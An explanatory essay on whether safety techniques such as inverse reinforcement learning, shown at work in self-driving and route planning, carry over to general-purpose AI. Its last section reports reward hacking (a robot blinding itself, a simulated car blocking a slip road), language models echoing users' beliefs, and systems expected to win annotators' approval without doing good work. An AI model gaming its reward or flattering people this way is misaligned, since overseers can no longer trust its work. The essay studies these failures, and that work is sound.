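# Whether safety techniques from present-day systems, such as inverse reinforcement learning, transfer to general-purpose AI

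## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and what transfer would mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from their behaviour. Engineers have applied it to helicopter flight, taxi routes and motorway driving. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using it for the much larger task of teaching human values to general-purpose AI systems (systems that handle many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically built them for). They disagree about how far success with driving is evidence that IRL could do this.

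A recent traffic study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, illustrates the smaller job. They applied IRL to drone recordings of 110,500 vehicles over 147 hours on a German motorway near Cologne. They selected 1,024 episodes in which another car followed within one second of the driver, and 465 in which the car behind stayed at least three seconds back. For each group they recovered a score for every combination of speed and distance, high for combinations drivers seemed to prefer and low for those they seemed to avoid. A simulated driver trained on these scores followed the car ahead much as the real drivers had.

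The question of transfer is whether the same procedure, given records of how people work, shop, write and argue, could let a general assistant learn what those people care about. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the best-known proponent of using inverse reinforcement learning to learn human values. They add that the project would eventually involve artificial agents far more powerful than any living person and acting on a much broader scale. They think the approach is promising overall but has many pitfalls that are easy to miss.

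### States, actions, rewards and policies

IRL uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which behaviour earns the most reward. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. In the model that Liu and colleagues used, it consists of four numbers: the distance to the car ahead, the driver's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the difference between the two speeds. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, here accelerating or braking. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after the driver acts, and for a car it follows largely from the laws of motion. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions.

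A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each situation or course of action a number for how good it is. A comfortable gap at the speed of the traffic might earn a high number and a gap of two metres a very low one. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, because each step into the future multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule, such as "brake gently when the gap falls below 30 metres", that gives the action to take in each state or the probability of taking it. The states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*.

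In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. Writing a good reward function is hard. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This reward ignores the danger of merging too close to the car ahead or behind, so the designer adds more terms and then has to balance them against one another. *Learning from humans* (2018), an introductory article in The Gradient, describes the difficulty as having to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

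IRL reverses the problem. The researcher supplies the states, the actions, usually the transition function, and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of human behaviour. The computer then searches for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Russell (1998) posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and had in mind uses that included modelling human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and showed that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

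*Imitation learning* can produce similar-looking behaviour more directly. An imitation learner trains on pairs of states and actions until it does what the demonstrator did, without inferring a reward function. The difference matters when conditions change. A policy copied from a car with good brakes is a poor guide for a loaded lorry, but a reward function that penalises small gaps still applies, and a new round of reinforcement learning can be used to learn when the lorry has to brake. Transferability was part of IRL's original appeal. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi similarly argue that even a small change in how noisily the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function may need only an extension to cover new states.

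The two approaches overlap in practice, because engineers often use IRL as a means of imitation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two purposes set different standards. An engineer who wants a car to drive like a person only needs an inferred reward that helps it do so, while someone who wants to know what drivers want needs the reward to match their preferences. In the motorway study, for example, drivers with a car close behind them kept an average of 2.48 seconds from the car in front, against 3.67 seconds otherwise, and the recovered reward was mostly positive in states where the driver was closing on the car ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to pressure from behind. The reward function is good enough for predicting what tailgated drivers do, but it would be an odd description of their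 values, since presumably few of them want to be closer to the car in front.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

To work backwards from behaviour to rewards, a researcher first needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest is that people always choose what is best for them, but one careless lane change would then refute every sensible reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more forgiving rule, which many later methods adopted in some form. Where every action has a predictable result, the probability of a trajectory is

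P(trajectory) = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all the trajectories available,

where r is the total reward along the trajectory and exp(r) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power r. "Maximum entropy" refers to how they arrived at the rule. Many probability distributions over trajectories agree with the average features of the demonstrations (miles on main roads, say, or number of left turns). From these they chose the most spread-out one, which favours no trajectory beyond what the averages require.

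Suppose a driver approaching slower traffic has three options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Trajectory | Reward r | exp(r) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off early and settle at a steady gap | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Close up, then brake late | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Stay close to the bumper ahead | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The driver usually takes the best trajectory, sometimes the second best, and occasionally a bad one.

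An observer who doesn't know the rewards can run this calculation backwards. In 1,000 approaches, the observer counts 665 of the first kind, 245 of the second and 90 of the third. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, so the difference between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the trajectories' frequencies. That is ln(665/245), or about 1, for the first two trajectories and ln(245/90), also about 1, for the last two. This recovers the gaps between the rewards but not the rewards themselves, because rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same frequencies as 102, 101 and 100. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

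Even the size of the gaps between rewards depends on an assumption. The formula above fixes the amount of randomness in a person's choices. A more general version replaces r with βr, where a larger β describes a more consistent person. If a second driver's counts are 507, 307 and 186, setting β to 1 gives rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, so this driver seems to care half as much about good following as the first. Setting β to 0.5 gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so the driver seems to care just as much as the first but to be more erratic. The counts fit both accounts equally well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets the scale to 1. This is harmless for many purposes, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best. But the scale matters when comparing how strongly two people feel, which a general assistant serving many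 people might have to do.

The assumption about how behaviour follows from a reward function is the *behavioural model*, and every IRL method contains one. *Boltzmann rationality* is among the commonest. Under it, people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Skalse and Abate give the usual version for a single action a in a state s:

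P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all actions a′,

where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward a person could expect from taking action a and behaving optimally ever after. They describe this as a form of noisy optimality.

The formula looks much like the one for whole trajectories, but applying it action by action can give different answers. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two points. Routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch of road, while route 3 is separate from the start. A model that assigns probabilities to whole routes gives each a third. A model that assigns them at each junction gives route 3 a half and the other two a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two roads of equal value and only later between routes 1 and 2. The discrepancy is more troubling when the models are used to infer preferences from observed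 traffic. If drivers split evenly among the three routes, the whole-route model implies that the routes are equally good, while the junction model, with β at 1, implies that routes 1 and 2 are each better than route 3 by ln 2, or about 0.69. The traffic counts don't show which model describes the drivers.

It is also unclear what the randomness in these models represents. Economists have long used an almost identical model, called dynamic discrete choice, to study decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. In their version, people make no mistakes. Each option carries a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see, and the person picks the best option after taking these into account. Kang proves that, with suitable conventions, this model and the maximum-entropy model used in IRL produce the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions could separate them. For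 example, a driver who brakes late may have been inattentive or may have had a good reason that the drone did not record.

People do not always do what would best serve their own aims, because of error, bias, ignorance or weakness of will. This *suboptimality* is the central difficulty in learning values from behaviour, since the system has to know which behaviour was a mistake. A mismatch between the behavioural model and how people really act is called *misspecification*, and Skalse and Abate regard some degree of it as unavoidable. They note that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

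### What the data can and cannot settle

Misspecification is a separate problem from *identifiability*, which is whether any amount of data could single out one reward function. Even when the behavioural model is correct, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. For example, in methods that assume perfect choice, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Noisy models avoid this particular problem. If all rewards were zero, they would predict that each of the three trajectories in the table occurs a third of the time, and the counts of 665, 245 and 90 rule that out.

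A subtler ambiguity remains. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the driver's reward at each step by adding Φ of the present state and subtracting γ times Φ of the next one. Over a whole journey these changes cancel, because the amount subtracted on entering a state is added back, at the same discount, one step later. Only Φ of the starting state is left, and the driver's actions don't affect it. The new reward function may look quite different from the old one, but it leads to the same behaviour. Kang proves that no change of this kind alters behaviour under the maximum-entropy model, so richer data from the same setting cannot show which version is the true one. He credits a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and later work, with showing that the model leaves no other ambiguity.

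Economists deal with this ambiguity by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state. Another solution is to use more varied demonstrations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations of the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, are enough to recover it up to a constant. Within a single environment the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because all the candidate reward functions lead to the same behaviour there. They differ only by reward terms that cancel out, but this cancelling depends on how actions lead to states. On a different road or in a different vehicle the terms may no longer cancel, so two reward functions that produced the same driving on the motorway near Cologne can produce different driving.

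### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much of this matters depends on what the learned values are for. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum, a distinction that much of the later discussion relies on. At the narrow end, an AI system learns the smaller goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors, but it does not set its own direction. At the ambitious end, the system learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. It might adopt quite different plans over months and years if these served the person's real aims better.

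*Narrow value learning* means learning what people want well enough to act well within a limited domain. *Ambitious value learning* means learning it well enough that a far more capable system could safely act on it anywhere. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) distinguishes the two by the performance they aim for. Much work on IRL is a form of imitation, which at best equals the human demonstrator. Ambitious value learning seeks a function that captures what humans care about, so that a system pursuing it more capably than they can would leave them better off than their own efforts would.

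Human error is a bigger problem for the ambitious learner than for the narrow one. A car that only needs to drive like a competent person can copy the occasional late braking and still be acceptable. A system meant to do better than people has to identify the late braking as a mistake, and do the same for mistakes in careers, diets and laws. The ambitious learner also has to infer what people want in situations where there is hardly any behaviour to observe. Christiano gives population ethics and unforeseen technologies as examples, and doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many such cases.

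A general-purpose assistant falls somewhere between these two ends. Most of its work is tasks such as scheduling appointments and fixing bugs, but it works in so many domains that nobody can check its model of what the user wants in each one. That model also has to cover more as people give the assistant longer tasks.

### What "transfer" can mean

People who disagree about whether a safety technique "transfers" to general-purpose AI are sometimes answering different questions. The least demanding question is whether the same algorithm can run there. The mathematics above can, because the formula needs a set of options and some record of choices among them, and an assistant's possible replies can take the place of a driver's trajectories. But the numbers it produces may not have the same meaning for an assistant as they did for a driver.

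Whether safety techniques transfer depends on their assumptions, which may not hold in a new setting even if the algorithm can be used there. Steinhardt and Evans compare an expert parking a car with the videos and history books from which a system might learn about human life in general. In the parking case, the states and the driver's actions can be logged directly, and a simulator supplies the transition function. A video shows only part of the situation, the transition function is unknown, and another model must first decide what counts as an action. In their example, a pilot attacked in the cockpit hits back by reflex. Treating the blow as evidence of the pilot's values already assumes something about how values produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate also doubt that anyone can fully remove ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains.

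A weaker kind of transfer carries over only the lessons about what goes wrong, not the algorithm or its assumptions. Someone who has seen an IRL method mistake an erratic driver for an indifferent one knows to look for the same error in a system that learns from users' clicks, even if that system doesn't use IRL. The most general of these lessons is the mathematical argument that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes.

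Three views dominate the debate. The first is that safety work on present-day systems largely carries over, because more general systems will fail in recognisable versions of the same ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which broke accident risk down into five practical research problems, is close in spirit to this view. Sceptics about inverse reinforcement learning reply that learning values from behaviour works only in narrow domains, where a person's behaviour is a good enough standard and their mistakes do little damage. Others want a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and finds out by working with them, asking questions and accepting correction, rather than by watching from a distance.

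## How the technique works in self-driving cars and route planning

Engineers have applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to vehicles for about twenty years, and these systems provide much of the evidence that it works outside the laboratory. Most of them use IRL for one part of the task and hand-written rules or other kinds of training for the rest.

### From parking lots to Baidu's Apollo

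*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem that inverse reinforcement learning addresses to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. In 2004 the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed solving it by matching features. Their method describes driving by a few numbers, such as speed or distance from obstacles, and looks for a reward function whose best policy produces the same averages as the expert. By 2008 Abbeel and others had used the approach to steer a car around a parking lot. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) notes that this early work learned several driving styles from a handful of demonstrations. But nothing else in the parking lot moved, and the reward was a simple weighted sum of carefully chosen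 features.

Matching averages also does not determine a single policy, because many policies can produce the same averages. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues removed that ambiguity with their maximum-entropy method, which they tried on a routing problem.

Fan, Xia and colleagues then applied IRL to Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Apollo's *planner*, the software that decides where the car goes next, already used a reward function to choose between trajectories. Engineers traditionally tune such a function by hand, and testing a single setting can take thousands of driving scenarios.

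The method takes a recorded moment of expert driving, generates random trajectories from the same starting point, and adjusts the reward function so that the expert's trajectory scores higher than the random ones. It assumes that human drivers rank near the top on average, which is weaker than assuming they always choose best. It only compares trajectories within the same situation, so it never compares motorway driving with driving in a traffic jam. The training data consisted of 718 million frames from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving, along with 2.8 billion randomly generated trajectories for comparison.

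The tuned planner had no collisions in more than 3,400 simulated cases. An alternative version, trained by comparing human and random driving across all situations at once, also had none, but it drove less smoothly. It kept forward acceleration within the comfortable range 86.8% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the tuned planner. Baidu drove over 25,000 miles with the learned reward function between April and July 2018. Fan and colleagues call the performance good but do not report how many failures occurred on the road.

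### DriveIRL step by step

DriveIRL, a planner built by Phan-Minh and colleagues at the self-driving car company Motional, was the first to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. As the car moves, the planner repeatedly generates possible trajectories, discards the unsafe ones and scores the rest. It learns only the scoring from human demonstrations.

The generator combines a range of constant accelerations, from a hard brake of −5 m/s² to a moderate 1.5 m/s², with smooth paths that bring the car back to the centre of its lane. This usually gives 50 to 150 candidates.

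A hand-written safety filter then checks each candidate. It assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the candidate. For example, if the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 metres per second and the candidate holds that speed, the vehicle ahead would stop after about 14 metres. The car would cover 10 metres in the first second and at least another 20 while braking, so the candidate passes only if the gap is at least 17 metres, or 1.7 seconds of travel. In about 6% of the recorded scenarios, the human expert followed more closely than 1.7 seconds, so the filter sometimes requires a larger gap than the human experts kept.

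A small neural network scores the surviving candidates on six features that the engineers chose:

- time to collision, meaning the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user
- car-following information, which consists of the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's speed and the difference between the two
- the largest jerk along the trajectory (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch)
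- the largest sideways acceleration
- how well the trajectory continues the last second of driving
- how closely it keeps to the speed limit

The car-following numbers are the same four that described a state in the motorway study near Cologne. The network scores each feature between −1 and 1, taking the other features into account, then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is the candidate's reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

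Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network on about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. Training raises the probability that the maximum-entropy formula gives to the expert's choice among the candidates. The expert's exact path is never one of the candidates, so training uses the closest one instead. When the researchers trained on the exact path, the comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55. They attribute the drop to the network learning from a kind of trajectory that would never be among its choices on the road.

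The choice of stand-in mattered for safety too. An expert may stop just short of a lorry while the closest constant-acceleration candidate runs into it. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *TreeIRL*, a later paper from Motional, that DriveIRL's training therefore skips candidates that would collide with the recorded movements of other road users. When Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the system without this step in a sample of 1,000 simulated scenarios, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, or from about one scenario to about 36. A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the lower figure rests on a single crash. The experts had a collision rate of zero in the test data, so the fault probably lay in how the system translated their driving into training examples, and the engineers had to add their own rule to exclude bad ones.

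On the busy Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL without the safety filter drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route by itself. The human safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. With the filter on, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles by itself, and the driver took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to support strong conclusions about safety.

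### TreeIRL and the value of search

Motional's engineers later found that DriveIRL's fixed set of candidates was a weakness. In most situations, the majority accelerated or braked too much, and sometimes none was suitable. TreeIRL replaces the fixed set with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo used the same method to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

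TreeIRL plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step it can apply one of five values of jerk, which allows about 150 billion (5¹⁶) sequences. The search makes only 400 passes through them. It scores outcomes with a hand-written reward function that weights collisions and lack of clearance at 10 and jerk at 0.05. It then sends 100 promising candidates to a scorer trained by IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving, which picks the most human-like one. Tomov and colleagues describe this as leaving safety and progress to the search and comfort to IRL.

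One study compared four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. A *cut-in* occurs when another vehicle moves abruptly into the gap ahead, and a *failure* occurs when the safety driver takes over to prevent a collision or a traffic-light violation.

| Road result | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with safety filter | Search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
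| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |
| Miles per car-following failure | 2.57 | 87.9 | 57.9 | no failures |
| Miles per cut-in failure | 5.36 | 43.95 | no failures | no failures |
| Miles per traffic-light failure | 8.04 | 12.56 | 19.3 | 67.1 |
| Miles per uncomfortable event | 1.74 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.42 |

Tomov and colleagues say TreeIRL is about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That figure fits only car-following failures, where DriveIRL had 25 in 64 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268. Across all safety takeovers, the improvement is about twelvefold. It is less than threefold over DriveIRL with its filter or over search alone, and those comparisons rest on 13 to 15 takeovers per planner. Takeovers also depend partly on judgement, and when the engineers replayed them in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

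The table gives some idea of what IRL contributed. Adding a learned scorer to the search raised the miles between takeovers from 7.68 to 17.89 and reduced jerky driving from once every 2.8 miles to once every 13.4. So learning from human drivers helped with safety as well as comfort. But a learned scorer choosing from unfiltered options had by far the worst safety record of the four, and adding one hand-written filter improved that record nearly fivefold.

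The task was also narrower than driving in general. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted good adaptive cruise control, so they removed lane changes from the training data. TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along the centre of a lane, and other software steers. Both systems learned from people how fast to go along a lane already defined on the map, and both had a safety driver.

### Routes in Google Maps

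A single route-planning decision carries little risk of a crash, and people leave enormous numbers of records of their routes. Barnes and colleagues describe their work for Google Maps as the largest real-world use of IRL they know of. Their model of the road network has about 200 million states. For demonstrations, they used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The trips were made with navigation switched on and collected over two weeks, with identifying details removed.

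The reward function scores each stretch of road by its expected travel time, length, surface, speed limit and other properties. The largest model also learns a separate correction for individual stretches, which brings the total to 360 million parameters. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, though the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a correction that made Google Maps rank it above a long, narrow detour.

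Once the computer has worked out the costs, an ordinary search algorithm can find the best route between any two points. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested trip, which would be too slow for a service of this size.

Training was the harder part, since most IRL methods have to solve a full planning problem each time they adjust the reward. Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions with separate models and simplified the road graph. Their method also combines two models of driver behaviour. For the first ten steps away from the recorded route, it assumes that drivers choose noisily among the available paths. Beyond that, it assumes they follow the best route, which is much faster to compute. The method trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. Training the final global model still took the equivalent of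 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster.

A route counted as correct only if it matched the person's actual trip exactly. Google's existing method combined estimated travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. IRL improved on that method's accuracy by a relative 15.9% for cars worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers in the test cities. The share of car trips predicted exactly rose from about 43% to about 50%. The score measures how well the system predicts what people do, and some of the travellers were presumably following the app's own advice.

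The comparison also tested different models of driver behaviour. In nine test cities, using the same kind of reward model, a method that assumes drivers always take the best route matched 46.8% of car trips, while three methods that allow for noise in drivers' choices matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. One of the three treats drivers as choosing among whole routes, and another treats them as choosing one junction at a time. These two assumptions predicted trips almost equally well here, although they can imply different preferences from the same traffic, as the example of the three routes showed.

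### How copying errors compound

Imitation learning looks like a simpler way to get human-like driving because it needs no reward function. Its main weakness is that small errors compound. If a car that copies expert drivers drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, its training data contain few examples of how to get back, because experts seldom drive there. Its next error is therefore likely to be larger, and it soon reaches a position no expert was ever in, where its behaviour is unpredictable.

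Barnes and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. As a simplified example, suppose a copied policy has a 0.001 probability of going off course at each step and never recovers. It would spend an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. A policy that corrected every error within one step would average 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course.

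One remedy is to train the system to recover from errors. DriveIRL randomly shifted the car's starting position during training, typically by about a metre, so that the network would learn to choose trajectories that led back on course. Without these shifts, the share of simulated scenarios in which the car came too close to the vehicle ahead rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. Another remedy is *closed-loop* training, in which the system drives in a simulator and its actions affect the situations it faces next. IRL methods that train this way largely avoid compounding errors.

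Closed-loop training does not by itself teach a system how bad a collision is. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at the robotaxi company Waymo with over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. They cut the data into ten-second segments and trained a classifier to estimate how likely each was to end in a collision or near miss. They compared four ways of training a policy in simulation, counting a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

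| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation, the better of the two imitation methods. Its short, hand-written reward function penalised the car only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, and the car learned the rest of good driving by imitation. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and no human data produced swerving, abrupt acceleration and slow progress.

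Lu and colleagues group closed-loop imitation with IRL because both learn from demonstrations in a simulator without being given a reward. They suspect that the imitation policy did worse in hard cases because nothing explicitly penalised a crash. Clipping a parked car can look almost identical to passing it safely, so a method that rewards only resemblance to human driving will score the two almost the same.

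The advantage appeared only in difficult driving. Across all scenarios, the combined method covered less distance than closed-loop imitation and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failures was within the variation between training runs. The simulation replayed other vehicles from recordings, so they could not react to the car. The researchers examined 40 failures of each method and found that a replayed vehicle had run into the car in 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of imitation's. The combined method's real failure rate might therefore be lower than the rate in the table.

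### What robotaxis use in 2026

Waymo has since moved further from learning directly from human drivers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving and also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to use as training examples. The company once relied heavily on human driving data, but its cars have now covered far more miles without a driver than with one.

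By August 2026 that total had passed 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate onboard system checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it, much as DriveIRL's filter did. Neither post mentions IRL or explains how Waymo sets its rewards, so human judgements of good driving, or methods related to IRL, may still play a part there. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, which is well beyond the standard that imitating ordinary drivers would set.

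Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying more heavily on single "end-to-end" neural networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the purely end-to-end systems his company tried did not meet its safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards favour the company with the longest record. Its own service also has limits, and in November 2026 it temporarily took its cars off US freeways, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

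### The conditions that helped

IRL's successes on the road depended on favourable conditions, including good demonstrations. Motional and Baidu recorded skilled drivers at work, and in most situations copying such a driver is close to the best a car can do. Google Maps had to learn from ordinary travellers, so its engineers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after this filtering, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect people's preferences.

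It also helped that only a few things mattered and engineers knew what they were. DriveIRL used six features, and Apollo's reward function used 21 inputs. Leaving out one of DriveIRL's features, time to collision, raised its simulated collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055, a larger increase than unsafe training examples caused. More driving data would not have fixed this, because a reward function cannot penalise something its inputs don't describe.

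The planners looked only six to eight seconds ahead. Tomov and colleagues gave extra weight to the first moments of each trajectory, partly because expert behaviour is easier to predict over a short period. Over a longer one, the driver may respond to something nobody could have foreseen, such as a traffic light turning green, and the algorithm would then attribute the response to unrelated features. Trips in Google Maps last much longer, but the destination is known and the road network stays largely the same throughout.

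Engineers could also write safety checks that did not depend on the learned reward, because much of the danger in driving can be described in simple physical terms. For example, a gap of less than 1.5 metres to the vehicle ahead is a serious warning sign whatever the driver prefers.

Finally, failure was measurable, because a collision or a takeover happens at a definite moment and engineers can count it, find its cause and test a repair. But simulation was a poor guide to the differences between Motional's planners. In 717 detailed simulations, all four had front collisions 3% to 5% of the time, but their takeover rates differed by a factor of twelve when engineers drove 536 miles around Las Vegas with someone ready to take the wheel.

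## The view that safety work on narrow systems carries over

Researchers who think safety work carries over to general-purpose AI want to keep working roughly as Motional's engineers did. They would find failures in existing systems, learn their causes, and have remedies ready before more capable systems fail in the same ways with worse results.

Amodei and colleagues made a well-known case for this approach in 2016. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and they thought this led to needless speculation. They preferred to start from practical problems in machine learning. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

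- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
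- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that work on such problems will help with general-purpose AI has three premises:

1. Accidents in simple systems and in powerful ones have the same causes.
2. Researchers can test remedies on the systems they have now.
3. The remedies keep working, or improve, as systems become more capable.

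Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives can have general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. One is Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Another cause is feedback, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and makes them more popular still. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

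They expected these problems to grow for several reasons. Reinforcement learning ties a system more closely to its surroundings. Complex environments contain more things to break, and dangerous reward hacking may require a sophisticated system. People also have less chance to correct a system that acts by itself than one that only makes recommendations.

In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, described how this can happen in a traffic simulator that civil engineers use. A self-driving car among human drivers was rewarded for raising the average speed of all the cars. With a small neural network, the car learned to time its merge onto the motorway so that nobody had to slow down, and a somewhat larger network did this more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the car learned to park on the slip road and block it, which let the traffic already on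 the motorway move fast enough to raise the average despite the stationary car. As a made-up example, nine cars at 30 metres per second and one at zero average 27, which is higher than if all ten shared the road at 25. Steinhardt suggests that average journey time might have been a better reward, but nobody had reason to notice the difference until the network was large enough to exploit it.

The example supports the premise about shared causes, because a small mistake in the reward became serious as the system improved. But it is a problem for the premise about testing, since an engineer who tried only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, Steinhardt reports that only language models above about 10 billion parameters tended to tell users what they already seemed to believe. Still, researchers discovered both failures by studying actual systems, and the traffic jam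 happened in a simulator. Testing can work if it continues at each new scale, but finding no failure at one scale is weak evidence about the next.

The 2016 paper offers least support for the premise that remedies will keep up with more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues say only that their suggestions for preventing reward hacking "might be scaled up or combined to yield more robust solutions". The history of preference learning is somewhat encouraging. Steinhardt traces it to research on human-robot interaction and notes that language models trained this way in English also followed instructions better in French. But he also expects an arms race between AI systems and human annotators, because a more capable system has more ways to win their approval without doing a good job.

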